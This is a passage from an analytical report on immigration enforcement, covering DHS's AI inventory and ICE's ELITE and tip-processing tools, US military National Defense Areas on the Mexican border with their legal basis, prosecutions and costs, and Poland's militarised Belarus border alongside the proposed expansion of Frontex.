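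The argument is much less convincing when officers choose an apartment complex because the map shows many pins there. The map is then a principal reason for the operation, and the stops that follow restrict people's liberty. But the memorandum covers only a system's AI functions and excludes software that follows only rules written by people. If Palantir's engineers wrote the formula for ELITE's confidence score by hand, the score falls outside the memorandum, however many people it affects. If the score comes from a model trained on data, DHS should have included it in its entry.

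The inventory entry can be accurate about the AI and still leave out most of what ELITE does, which may explain why the ACLU, a civil liberties group, thinks the inventory significantly understates the tool's scope. DHS could settle the question by publishing a general description of how the score works. FedScoop notes that the 2025 inventory was the first to include Palantir.

DHS rated Mobile Fortify as high-impact, but ICE's entry described the required impact assessment as still in progress when officers were already using the app. A high-impact rating therefore does not guarantee that the safeguards are in place before officers start using a tool.

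Fewer of these rules apply to military use of similar software. The memorandum does not cover AI in a "national security system", a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. The Defense Department does not have to list individual uses of AI in a public inventory, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements. Maven would normally be excluded as a national security system, while DHS lists ELITE in its inventory and has not claimed that exclusion for it. If soldiers took over locating migrants and used a military system to do it, the public could lose even the short inventory entry now available. The EU's AI Act also has an exemption for national security.

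### What people do with a computer's advice

DHS's argument also assumes that officers can judge an output independently. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this a myth, because people cannot unsee what the software has shown them. She makes the same point about Anduril's towers. DHS does not count the towers as high-impact because they "merely" alert agents to something they detect, but the alert still determines where the agents go.

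Experiments give her some support. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events it did not flag, and did worse at monitoring than those without it. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

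Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 with a total of 2,854 participants, that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. The third experiment, on civil servants, did not replicate that result, but it took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made them more careful.

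The Dutch results are evidence against the idea that people trust computers more than experts, but not against the idea that advice influences them, because both groups received advice. Neither study tested ICE officers, and the testimony about inaccurate leads suggests that officers may be warier than people in an experiment. An officer who distrusts the map may still use it to decide where to go, because ELITE offers no equally quick alternative.

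ICE uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and recommend which are urgent, according to DHS's inventory entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, which rates the tool as not high-impact. Analysts see the summary before they review the details. This order saves time, but it risks the confirmation bias that Bolt warned of in the Home Office's visa tool.

As with the Home Office's IPIC tool, a second team could check a random sample of ELITE's leads. If officers rejected 2% of leads and the second team found errors in 30%, officers would be missing most of the errors.

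### Lawsuits, an audit and paid searches

Most of the pressure for more information comes from outside ICE. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued ICE and DHS to obtain Palantir contracts, training material and correspondence. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that the ACLU has sued over stops and arrests in Minnesota, some of which involved facial recognition. In early 2026 the DHS inspector general opened an audit of how the department collects, shares and protects biometric and other personal data in immigration enforcement.

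Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that ELITE may also break a law on matching records between agencies. The law requires a formal agreement and gives people notice and a chance to correct errors before an agency acts against them. The researchers acknowledge that it may not apply. It mainly covers checks on federal benefits, payments and payrolls, so a court could well decide that it doesn't cover a search for someone's home.

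The risk of misuse inside ICE is easier to establish. In September 2026 Loftus reported that new deportation officers could open ELITE before their background checks were complete. ICE had recently added more than 12,000 employees. The government had never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE, and neither DHS nor Palantir responded to Loftus's questions. An officer with a grudge could use the app to find a former partner's address, so ICE should at least record every search and withhold access until an officer's checks are finished.

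ICE also pays private contractors to find people. *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (YAC News, 6 December 2026) reported that these contractors receive bonuses. It also reported that two in three of the people arrested on the street had no criminal record. Many of them could still be deportable, since overstaying a visa is not in itself a crime, but the figure is hard to reconcile with ICE's emphasis on violent criminals. Bonuses give contractors a reason to submit doubtful addresses. ICE could reduce that incentive by paying only for addresses it later confirms and deducting money for those that send officers to the wrong home.

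## Military zones on the US-Mexico border

Soldiers do part of the enforcement work on the US-Mexico border. By March 2026 the government had put more than 800 miles of the border, over 40% of its length, under military control, according to Airwars' *More than 40% of U.S.-Mexico border has been handed over* (2026). The government calls these strips National Defense Areas. Anyone who enters one without permission is trespassing on a military installation, so soldiers can detain them there, which they could not do when a civilian agency ran the land.

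### How the land became a base

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border and signed an order on the military's role in protecting the country's "territorial integrity". In March, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, set up Joint Task Force–Southern Border to run the operation. Combat divisions take turns commanding it. The 1st Armored Division took over in May 2026, according to U.S. Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for North America. At first, the soldiers tracked suspected crossings in areas CBP assigned to them.

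On 11 April 2025, in a memorandum known as NSPM-4, the president directed the military to "take a more direct role in securing our ...", as quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside* (2026). Civilian departments had to give the military control of the federal land it needed, and the defence secretary had to protect that land as he would a base.

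The government transferred the land under two laws, neither of which required a vote in Congress. ACLU of New Mexico's *The "Invisible" Military Bases at the Border* explains that in New Mexico, Arizona and California, the Interior Department used an emergency clause in the law on public lands, which allows three-year withdrawals of land to preserve "values that would otherwise be lost". In Texas, the commission that carries out boundary and water agreements with Mexico declared land along the Rio Grande "excess" and transferred it through the government's property agency. The ACLU considers the Texas transfers practically permanent because reversing them would require a new transfer. Joint Base San Antonio, which administers some of the land, describes the transfer of that land as temporary.

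Finally, the Defense Department attached each strip to an existing base, sometimes a distant one. The New Mexico zone, for example, belongs to Fort Huachuca, in Arizona.

| Zone | Date | Size | Parent base |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | April 2025 | 170 to 180 miles, about 109,650 acres | Fort Huachuca (Army) |
| Texas | May 2025 | Just over 60 miles, El Paso to Fort Hancock | Fort Bliss (Army) |
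| South Texas | June 2025 | About 250 miles of the Rio Grande, after an extension in 2026 | Joint Base San Antonio (Air Force) |
| Yuma, Arizona | August 2025 | Disputed | Marine Corps Air Station Yuma |
| California | December 2025 | 760 acres | Naval Air Facility El Centro |
| Del Rio–Falcon, Texas | Announced February 2026 | About 150 miles | Joint Base San Antonio (Air Force) |

Published figures for the size of the Yuma zone conflict. The Interior Department transferred about 285 acres there, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, while Straight Arrow News' *US expands National Defense Areas along Arizona, Texas border* gives the zone's length as about 100 miles. A zone with that area and length would average less than 24 feet wide. MyBaseGuide, a commercial website, gives 32 square miles, about 72 times the area the Interior Department transferred. The zone probably includes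 land from other sources, but the public should not have to guess. In December 2026, Meyer (2026) still found in *Mapping the Militarized Border* that it was considerably harder than it should be to determine where the zones begin and end.

### What a soldier may do inside a zone

Before April 2025, a soldier who saw someone climb over the wall in New Mexico would have reported that person to the Border Patrol. U.S. Northern Command's *Enhanced Authorities in the New Mexico National Defense Area* (2025) also lets soldiers in the zone detain the person until a law enforcement officer takes over, search them briefly for safety, and give them emergency medical care. Soldiers may use crowd control on groups to protect themselves or military property.

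Federal prosecutors can charge a person who crosses the border illegally into a military zone with three offences instead of one. The first is illegal entry, a misdemeanour with a maximum of six months in prison. The others are wilfully breaking a security regulation on defence property, which carries up to a year, and entering a military installation for an unlawful purpose. Congress passed one of the trespass statutes in 1909 to keep spies away from arsenals.

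These charges apply to anyone caught in a zone, even if no soldier was involved, and soldiers rarely make the arrests. Troops detained nobody in the first weeks. In June 2025 they held three people near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, and handed them to CBP. By March 2026 a deployment of about 1,500 troops had made 68 apprehensions, a task force spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026), which investigated the zones with ProPublica. By then, prosecutors had charged at least 4,700 people with trespassing. Even if all 68 were among them, the Border Patrol or other civilian officers must have caught more than 98% of those charged.

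Mirasola wrote in August 2026 that the military had arrested "hundreds" of people in the zones. The later date may explain part of the difference from the task force's count, but soldiers would have had to make arrests several times faster than before to reach even 200. The task force's count is more specific and comes from the organisation that commands the soldiers.

The number of people soldiers apprehend is an incomplete measure of their work, because soldiers also spot people whom Border Patrol agents then arrest. The task force could publish how many Border Patrol arrests began with a soldier's report. It would also need to show how many of the people arrested would have been found anyway by CBP's own towers and patrols.

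### Is guarding this land a military purpose?

The government argues that the zones comply with the Posse Comitatus Act, which bans using troops to enforce the law, because two exceptions to the ban apply.

One exception is the military purpose doctrine, which covers work such as guarding a base, even if it incidentally helps the police. In 1976 a federal appeal court allowed military personnel to arrest a civilian for a drug offence on a base. The other exception is a 2015 statute, section 2672 of the law on the armed forces. It requires the defence secretary to protect property under the department's control and lets him designate soldiers to make arrests there. He must first determine that the soldiers need this power, that they could not do the job as well without it, and that suitable training is available.

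This argument is strong if the land really is a base, but critics object to how it became one. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate's armed services committee, called the policy a "legal fiction". Mirasola points out that the Defense Department's own rules exclude any action whose main purpose is to help civilian police, or that serves as "a subterfuge" to avoid the Act.

A fair test of whether the mission was military is whether the Army would have wanted the land if nobody had been crossing it illegally, and the reasons it gave for its request make that doubtful. The Army cited foreign terrorist threats, but it also wanted more patrols, barriers against unlawful entry, and less migration, smuggling and trafficking. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that some zones are mostly empty land, but argues that soldiers must be able to remove people who might spy on them, prepare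 an attack or run a drug laboratory. Those dangers could be real, but the troops face them in the desert only because the government sent them there to control the border, so the need to protect them cannot by itself show that the mission was military to begin with.

The critics could still lose in court. Section 2672 applies regardless of why the department controls a property. In 2014 the Supreme Court also held that, for one of the two trespass statutes, an installation extends as far as its commander's area of responsibility. A judge who found that the government had transferred the land lawfully might therefore never consider why it did so.

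The legality of the transfers is the weakest point in the government's defence, because the Office of Legal Counsel did not examine it and assumed that the departments had followed the law. In October 2026 the New Mexico Wildlife Federation, Battalion Search and Rescue and the Southern Border Communities Coalition sued, challenging this assumption. Terrill (2026) reports in *Military takeover of New Mexico borderlands challenged in court* that they accuse the government of illegally turning more than 100,000 acres of public land into a military installation to get round the limits on using troops for law enforcement. They have a good argument about the emergency clause, since a law meant to preserve the value of land is an odd basis for immigration patrols. The government can reply that crossings damage the land. CBP cited erosion, litter and vehicle traffic when it announced the Yuma zone.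 If the plaintiffs win, the New Mexico land will no longer be a base, and neither exception will cover soldiers who detain people on it.

In August 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel extended the argument beyond the zones' boundaries, concluding that soldiers may arrest a trespasser who has just left a zone, much as they could chase an arsonist who ran off a base. Mirasola replies that section 2672 mentions work outside military property only for the department's civilian staff. He adds that the three court cases the opinion relies on involved investigations of drug offences by service members or the theft of military equipment, and that none of the rulings allowed soldiers to pursue civilians routinely.

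Mirasola's objection is convincing as a reading of the statute, because exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act must be express. The arsonist example is a better argument for the older doctrine, since few people would want a soldier to stop at an invisible line and let the suspect escape. However, the opinion covers the "immediate vicinity" of a zone without setting a distance, and it takes no position on arrests far from the trespass. Commanders therefore have to decide whether an arrest half a mile away is too far.

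### Can someone trespass without knowing it?

Judges in the trespass cases have mostly had to decide what the defendants knew. The ACLU counted 4,674 cases in the first year: 2,637 in western Texas, 2,028 in New Mexico and nine elsewhere. The Texas Tribune found that courts had resolved more than 90% of the cases, and that prosecutors had dropped or judges had dismissed the trespass charges in about 60%.

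In May 2025 Gregory Wormuth, New Mexico's chief federal magistrate judge, ruled that the government had to prove that defendants knew what they were doing. Under the security-regulation law, they must know that they have entered the zone and that they are not allowed to enter it. Under the other law, they must know that they are entering military property. Judges dismissed charges against 98 people that month because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants had the required knowledge.

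Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops that there were signs in English and Spanish "all across the border wall". The Texas Tribune and ProPublica checked 1,300 New Mexico cases in which the government had recorded the distance to a sign. Most of the migrants had not come within 1,000 feet of one. In a Texas case, defence lawyers showed that a 12-by-18-inch sign was hard to read from ten feet away. The US attorney's office in New Mexico replied that what matters is where someone crossed the border, not where agents caught them. That is reasonable, but prosecutors could not always prove where the person had crossed.

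Jose Omar Flores-Penaloza offered to plead guilty to illegal entry if prosecutors dropped the trespass charges. They refused, and he spent 40 days in custody before his trial in June 2025. Prosecutors then could not establish where he had crossed or produce a clear map of the zone. Wormuth convicted him of illegal entry and acquitted him of trespass, saying there was "not a single bit of evidence" that he had entered the zone.

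The government argues that someone who knowingly crosses the border illegally already has a guilty mind, and so need not know about the military zone as well. The law usually ties guilt to the particular offence, though the argument has some appeal because the person was not doing anything innocent. A thief who steals a bag is guilty of theft, but a court would not convict him of knowingly carrying a gun if he did not know there was one inside. Judge Sarah Davenport made a similar objection, noting that the military charge exposed people to twice the penalty for illegal entry.

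To get around the early dismissals, prosecutors refiled more than 1,600 cases using an "information", a charging document that a judge does not review in advance for probable cause. One New Mexico judge received over 400 trespass cases in less than a month. The judge permanently dismissed the charges in one case, citing a pattern of disregard for defendants' rights in the roughly 800 cases the government had brought to the Las Cruces court.

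Texas produced more convictions, but many are poor evidence that the defendants knew about the zone. Fighting the charge could mean weeks or months in jail, whereas a guilty plea usually led to a sentence of time already served, followed by deportation. By 19 May 2025, 60 people had pleaded guilty. The government also won at trial in June, when a judge in El Paso convicted Dario Javier Trejo-Burbano, an Ecuadorian, and sentenced him to time served plus one business day, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The same month, a jury acquitted a woman named De La Cruz-Alvarez of entering the zone. *Woman Acquitted of Crossing into Military Border Zone Is Latest Legal Blow* (2025) quotes the US attorney for western Texas promising to keep prosecuting "aggressively".

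The main appeal concerns Komiljon Toirov, from Uzbekistan, whom Border Patrol agents found hiding in brush in the New Mexico zone on 4 May 2025. He speaks neither English nor Spanish, so he could not have understood the signs. Prosecutors wanted to keep him in jail until trial. In December the Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeal court for New Mexico, said they had produced "little to no evidence" for this, but it did not decide whether the law requires a defendant to know about the zone. In January 2026 the government asked the trial judge to dismiss the charges because it could not prove that Toirov knew. It then appealed against that dismissal, apparently to get a ruling on its theory. The appeal was still pending when the ACLU published its report.

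The Border Patrol has found a simpler way to prove knowledge. Agents ask people they catch in a zone to sign a form acknowledging that they entered without permission, and put it in their immigration file. In New Mexico, these forms and earlier trespass charges helped prosecutors obtain 20 guilty pleas from people who crossed again. This evidence meets the judges' objection, at least for people who could read the form, but prosecutors can use it only if the person crosses again.

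### Hunters, hikers and lost boundaries

The zones also affect people who live north of the border. The New Mexico zone is about a mile deep on average, and most of it used to be public land. Other zones consist of small pieces next to private or state property, so someone can leave a neighbour's field and walk onto a military base. A hiker arriving from the north can't read the signs on the wall that face Mexico. The ACLU says that other signs often stand well back from the boundary, and that the Defense Department has failed to publish accurate maps.

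Officials at the border have also been unsure where people are allowed. A Border Patrol agent told a ProPublica reporter that the military did not allow people in a parking area, although the reporter had heard otherwise the day before. The Army later said its map of the New Mexico zone did not include the parking area.

Some residents welcome the troops. The Christian Science Monitor found mixed feelings in New Mexico and Texas, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Hunters told USA Today that they feared being charged for a mistake. The government's theory in the Toirov case should not convict them, because it depends on the defendant having crossed the border illegally, but soldiers could still detain and search a lost hunter before anyone knew why he was there. Volunteers who search the desert for missing migrants face the same risk, and closing land in southern New Mexico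 to them would make the count of deaths even less complete.

The Defense Department could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing exact boundaries in a form that phone maps can use. Better maps would also help prosecutors, who have struggled to show judges where the zones are.

### Paying for border control from the defence budget

The Defense Department committed $2.64 billion to southern border operations between October 2024 and the end of March 2026, according to GAO's *Southern Border Security* (2026). The auditors consider the department's figures acceptable approximations.

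| Purpose | Amount ($ million) | Eligible for repayment by DHS ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Border security, including patrols, aircraft and intelligence | 1,450 | 299 |
| National Defense Areas | 387 | 0 |
| Immigration detention in the continental US | 366 | 0 |
| Permanent barriers | 275 | 0 |
| Intercepting threats before they reach the border | 73 | 0 |
| Detention at Guantánamo Bay | 66 | 6 |
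| Messaging against cartels and other criminal groups | 25 | 0 |

DHS may therefore have to repay about 12% of the total. It owes nothing for the 2025 financial year, when the military helped for free. Some support has been eligible for repayment since October 2025, but patrols inside the zones have not, because they count as the military's own activity. DHS may be billed when soldiers patrol a stretch of desert at CBP's request, but making that stretch a National Defense Area transfers legal powers and also moves the cost of patrols to the defence budget.

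Most of the money for 2025 came from other military programmes. The department moved $1.74 billion, which helped pay for new bases in the desert. Of this, 73% had been for maintaining and renovating its own buildings. Another $336 million came from the budgets for moving service members and their families between posts, though the Army later restored $290 million of its share.

Congress had less control over this funding than usual. The department normally needs approval from congressional committees to move large sums between programmes, but in 2025 Congress passed a full-year stopgap budget without the usual detailed instructions, so the department wrote the changes into its starting budget. Officials told GAO that the approval rules did not apply before that budget existed, and that they had consulted Congress. Congress did approve $1 billion for military border work in the July 2025 budget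 law, which mentions National Defense Areas. This weakens the claim that Congress had no say, although it voted after the first zones had been created.

Some projects were expensive for what they achieved. A contract for about six miles of steel barrier in the New Mexico zone cost $79 million, or about $13 million a mile. The military also prepared to help detain 30,000 people at Guantánamo Bay, but scaled the operation down within weeks, partly because building facilities that met ICE's standards would have cost too much. The administration has requested another $1.47 billion for 2027, which suggests that it does not regard the military's role as a short emergency measure.

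### Buoys, drones and a heat ray

The military watches the zones with foot and vehicle patrols, helicopters and fixed surveillance posts. It is also sharing more military equipment and technology with CBP, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the armed forces. In the Rio Grande, the government has begun installing hundreds of miles of orange buoys, each nearly five feet across and fitted with sensors. Along parts of the river, buoys carry written warnings of prosecution, and loudspeakers repeat the warnings in Spanish.

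Part of the $73 million for intercepting threats pays for more sensors in the air, at sea and below the surface. The sensors are meant to detect migrants and drugs before they reach the border, so the military's surveillance now extends well beyond the strips of land it controls.

Soldiers also have to deal with other people's drones, which smugglers can use to watch patrols. Nagle (2026), in *Departments of Defense, Transportation, and Homeland Security Announce Southern Border Drone Ban*, reports that the three departments banned unauthorised drones at the southern border in October 2026 and that Hegseth vowed to shoot down cartel drones. The ban makes it easier to act against an unknown drone but no easier to identify it. The operator may be a farmer who has not heard of the ban and is checking on cattle.

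Anti-drone weapons can endanger other aircraft. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso and southern New Mexico. The ACLU reports that CBP had used an anti-drone laser without proper authorisation. El Paso's airspace reopened within hours, but part of New Mexico's stayed closed for several days.

In October 2026 DHS also obtained permission to test a heat-ray weapon. Such devices beam millimetre waves that heat the surface of the skin, causing pain that makes people move away. The permission does not cover using the weapon on migrants. Before doing that, DHS would need to know how it affects children, people weakened by the heat, and people trapped between the beam and a wall, as well as healthy volunteers who can step out of the beam.

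### What reduced the crossings?

The Justice Department says the trespass prosecutions have been "a significant deterrent" to illegal crossings, but it gave the Texas Tribune no evidence. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the department's argument in court, because a charge can deter only people who have heard of it, and the government has been trying to convict people who had not. The prosecutions might still discourage people who have signed the form, or whose relatives came home and told them about the charge.

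Crossings fell steeply before the emergency declaration, the task force and the first military zone, so none of these could have caused that decline. The Border Patrol apprehended about 250,000 people on the southwest border in December 2023 and about 47,000 in December 2024, a fall of roughly 80%. Mexico stopped many more migrants on their way north during that year, and in June President Biden restricted asylum for people who crossed illegally.

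The number then fell by roughly another 80%, to about 8,300 in February 2025. This second drop coincided with Trump's return, and the troops may have contributed to it, since reinforcements began to arrive in January. But on his first day Trump also closed the border to most asylum seekers and cancelled the appointments that had let people enter legally to make a claim. Many migrants had been giving themselves up to agents to ask for asylum. The new rules removed their main reason to cross, while the presence of soldiers would have made little difference to them.

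The zones came too late to have caused either drop. The 98,708 apprehensions in the 2026 financial year average about 8,200 a month, almost the same as in February 2025, two months before the New Mexico zone was created. The zones may still have stopped the numbers from rising again. If soldiers helped agents catch a larger share of those who crossed, crossings fell more sharply than apprehensions did.

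Researchers could estimate the zones' effect by comparing the New Mexico border with stretches that became zones months later, since the asylum rules changed everywhere at once. If crossings fell from 1,000 to 600 a month in New Mexico and from 1,000 to 900 on the other stretches, the zone might account for about 300 of the 400 fewer crossings. As with the towers, some of those 300 people might have crossed elsewhere, and researchers would also have to allow for extra troops or new barriers that arrived at the same time. The Border Patrol already records where and when it catches people, so the government could publish such a comparison before it asks Congress for another year's money.

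## Poland's border with Belarus: migration treated as a hybrid attack

Poland has stationed thousands of soldiers on its 418-kilometre border with Belarus. They work beside civilian border guards, much as American troops do on the border with Mexico. But the Polish government has a justification that Washington lacks, because Belarus has been sending people across the border. Polish and EU officials call this the "instrumentalisation" of migration, a hostile state's use of migrants to put pressure on another country. They treat it as a hybrid attack, a term that also covers sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of open war.

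### How Belarus brought people to the border

In August 2020 Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus since 1994, claimed victory in an election that EU governments considered rigged, and police crushed the protests that followed. The EU imposed sanctions, then tightened them after Belarus forced a passenger jet to land in Minsk in May 2021 and arrested a dissident journalist who was on board. Lukashenko replied that Belarus had been stopping drugs and migrants, and that Europeans would now have to catch them themselves.

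That summer, travel agents in Baghdad and elsewhere sold packages that combined a Belarusian visa, a flight to Minsk and a hotel. Drivers then took people to the forests along the border. Many later said Belarusian guards showed them where to cross, cut the wire for them and beat those who tried to turn back. *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus* (Notes from Poland, 2026) reports that Belarus encouraged, helped or forced tens of thousands of people to cross into the three countries.

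Evidence of Belarusian state involvement comes from sources other than Polish officials, who have an obvious interest in blaming Belarus. Lukashenko told the BBC in November 2021 that it was "absolutely possible" his troops had helped migrants into Poland, though he denied inviting them. Pressure on the border also eased after the EU persuaded airlines and governments in the Middle East to stop carrying likely migrants to Minsk. The European Court of Human Rights has since accepted that Belarus used migration to destabilise its neighbours. However, Belarus does not belong to the court's parent body, the Council of Europe, and was not a party to the cases, so nobody argued its side. The evidence of state involvement is strongest for 2021. Commercial smugglers use the same route, so Belarusian officials may not have organised every later crossing.

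EU law now defines instrumentalisation. *The future of Frontex*, an October 2025 discussion paper from the Council of the EU, quotes the definition in the 2024 regulation on migration crises. A foreign state or hostile group instrumentalises migration when it encourages or facilitates people's movement to the EU's border, and its actions both indicate an intention to destabilise the EU or a member state and are liable to put essential functions at risk, such as keeping law and order.

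This definition does not depend on who is crossing, so it can apply even if all of them are refugees. One of the Strasbourg cases began with 32 Afghans who had fled after the Taliban took power. They crossed into Poland in August 2021, according to *Access to the territory and push backs*, part of AIDA, an asylum database that refugee-rights organisations compile. Polish officers would not let them go further and Belarusian forces would not let them return. They spent weeks in the border zone without food, water, shelter or medical help while officials ignored their requests for protection. Their fear of the Taliban was real even if Belarus used them to hurt Poland.

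### Soldiers, a fence and a closed strip

The Polish government sent soldiers to the border in the summer of 2021, and by November it had about 15,000 there. On 2 September it declared a state of emergency in 183 places near Belarus, which kept out journalists and aid workers. The emergency lasted 30 days at first, and the constitution allowed only one extension, of up to 60 days. Before the extension ran out, parliament passed a law that let the interior minister keep the area closed until the end of June 2022.

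The government also authorized pushbacks, the practice of returning people across the border without examining their asylum claims. An interior ministry regulation of August 2021 required border guards to take people back to the border line. A law that October allowed local commanders to order people caught just after crossing to leave at once, and officials to disregard most of their asylum applications. Polish courts later ruled against some of these returns.

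In the first half of 2022, contractors built 186 kilometres of steel fence, 5.5 metres high. An electronic system followed, with cables that detect movement near the fence and several thousand cameras. When a cable sets off an alarm, an operator in Białystok checks the nearest camera's feed and can send a patrol. The fence and electronics had a budget of about 1.6 billion zlotys, or roughly €350 million. People used ladders, saws and tunnels to get past the fence, or crossed where rivers and marshes interrupt it.

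Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, kept the border policy and in some ways hardened it, although its members had criticised their predecessors' conduct there. On 28 May 2024 a man on the Belarusian side stabbed a 21-year-old Polish soldier, Mateusz Sitek, through the fence, and Sitek died the following week. Poles also learned that military police had handcuffed soldiers for firing warning shots. In June the government again closed a strip along the border, about 60 kilometres long and in most places 200 metres deep.

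In July parliament changed the law so that soldiers and officers at the border commit no crime if they break the rules on using weapons while repelling a direct attack on the border or on someone's life or health, provided they have to act immediately. The government argued that a soldier who fears prosecution may hesitate and be killed. But Polish law already allowed self-defence, so the exemption matters mainly when a soldier has broken the rules. In a closed zone there may be no civilian witness who can say whether he had to break them. In August the army launched Operation Safe Podlasie, named after the border region, with up to 17,000 troops available, about 9,000 of them in reserve.

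In March 2025 Poland suspended the right to claim asylum at the Belarusian border. Each suspension lasts up to 60 days unless parliament agrees to extend it, which it has done repeatedly. Officers must still accept applications from several groups, including unaccompanied children, pregnant women, people who need special treatment because of their age or health, and anyone clearly at risk of serious harm in Belarus.

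### Counting attempts, pushbacks and deaths

The Polish Border Guard recorded about 39,700 attempts to cross illegally from Belarus in 2021, 15,700 in 2022, 26,000 in 2023 and 30,000 in 2024. The agency has an interest in showing that the threat continues, but its decision to count attempts rather than people matters more than any exaggeration. It means that pushbacks increase the number that officials use to justify them. If officers catch and push back 100 people, and each tries four more times, the figures show 500 attempts.

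In 2025 the government said that the strengthened barrier stopped 98% of attempts to cross. It can calculate this only from attempts that somebody noticed. Suppose officers record 30,000 attempts, of which 600 succeed, and another 3,000 people cross undetected. The barrier would then have stopped 29,400 of 33,000 attempts, or 89%. German police records of people arriving in Germany by way of Belarus could provide a partial check.

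The Belgian aid organisation 11.11.11, which campaigns against pushbacks, counted 13,600 of them from Poland in 2024. This figure too counts events, so the same person may appear several times. ECRE, a network of refugee-rights organisations, refers to documented cases of people at the border being pepper-sprayed, or losing their clothes and then being detained in freezing conditions. Much of this evidence comes from migrants and the volunteers who help them. They want the policy to end, but they are nearly the only people outside the security forces who know what happens in the forest.

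By the end of 2024, Polish activists had counted close to 90 deaths at the border since 2021. The true number is probably higher, because volunteers who might find bodies can't enter the closed strip and nobody independent can search the Belarusian side. The count also doesn't separate people who froze after a Polish pushback from those whom Belarusian guards had refused to let out of the forest, and many of the dead may belong to both groups.

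### From a border fence to East Shield

In May 2024 the government announced East Shield, a 10 billion zloty (€2.3 billion) programme to fortify the borders with Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad by 2028. It is meant to slow an invasion, a much more serious concern since Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, partly from Belarusian territory. The steel fence stops people on foot but would not stop tanks, and the programme adds anti-tank obstacles, shelters, surveillance equipment and defences against drones.

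Obstacles built for armoured vehicles have little to do with migration, but a thermal camera that can detect a reconnaissance team can also detect a migrant family. Whether East Shield becomes part of migration control therefore depends largely on who receives its sensor data and what they are allowed to do with it.

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and EU officials promised to move quickly on a "drone wall" along the eastern border. Companies that sell counter-drone technology were already competing for a role in it, according to *EU vows haste in 'drone wall' plan for eastern borders* (Höller, 2025). In October the European Commission put two related projects on its list of defence priorities for 2030. Eastern Flank Watch is meant to connect ground, air and sea defences from Finland to the Black Sea, and the European Drone Defence Initiative is a network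 of systems for detecting and stopping drones.

Several funds can pay for equipment of this kind.

| Fund | Official purpose | Relevant equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Border Management and Visa Instrument | Civilian border control | Surveillance drones, counter-drone systems |
| Security Action for Europe (SAFE) | Loans for defence purchases | Drones and counter-drone systems that states buy jointly |
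| European Defence Fund | Defence research and development | New drone and counter-drone technology |
| Poland's East Shield budget | Fortification against invasion | Sensors, counter-drone systems, physical obstacles |

The civilian border fund is the clearest case of money for equipment that serves both border control and defence. It offered €250 million in December 2025, €169 million more in 2026 for surveillance drones and related equipment, and another €130 million in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026). These offers total €549 million. The EU's treaties bar its ordinary budget from paying for military operations but allow it to pay for border guards' equipment. A radar that detects small drones can therefore count as border control in one budget and as defence in another. The EU's border budget thus buys some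 equipment that an army might otherwise have to buy, whereas the United States moved the cost of patrols to its defence budget by turning borderland into a military zone.

This can be a sensible use of money, because border guards and soldiers in the same forest should not each build a chain of radars, and a drone carrying cigarettes looks much the same on a screen as one carrying explosives. But military and border uses need different rules on data. An army may want to keep every track in case it reveals a pattern of reconnaissance, while a border agency should need a reason to keep a record of somebody walking near a village. Funding decisions could require each buyer to state which rules apply before switching the equipment on.

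### A larger Frontex

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new mandate for Frontex, the EU border agency that will also write the screening rules for ETIAS. According to the Commission's announcement, reproduced on the Norwegian EU law site Europalov as *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026), the agency's standing corps would gradually grow to 30,000 officers. Frontex would get a Quick Reaction Force for emergencies and a centre for monitoring public social media posts. It could also buy equipment for member states, including AI-enabled tools, and help carry out deportations from one non-EU country to another.

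Of the 30,000 officers, 17,000 would be a reserve of national border guards who stay in their normal jobs until Frontex needs them. The permanent corps would grow from a planned 10,000 to about 13,000. Frontex would double its own staff to about 6,000, and member states already second the other 7,000.

The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) gives Frontex's planned budget for 2028 to 2034 as €11.8 billion (roughly €1.7 billion a year), about double the present one. EU auditors doubted in 2021 that Frontex could manage its previous expansion, and in 2024 they found that it had not carried out some of their recommendations.

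The Council's own record makes it hard to accept the claim by Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for migration, that member states had asked for the expansion. The Council of the EU's *The future of Frontex* (2025), a December summary with the same title as the October paper, reports that most member states saw no operational need "at this stage" for a significantly larger corps. Statewatch notes that the figure of 30,000 had appeared long before those talks, in the political guidelines that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen issued in July 2024. Governments may have changed their minds during 2026, when a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city in north Africa, alarmed many of them. A reserve that leaves officers under national control is also easier for them to accept.

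Governments disagreed more sharply about drones and hybrid threats. In the October paper, the Danish government, which was chairing the talks, admitted that there was no clear-cut definition of a hybrid threat in border management. It asked whether Frontex should help watch the airspace above land borders, given recent incursions by drones and other flying objects that smugglers use. Some governments wanted this, but others insisted that the agency stay out of anything related to defence because the treaties leave national security to each state. Nearly all agreed that Frontex should help a country facing instrumentalised migration if that country asks.

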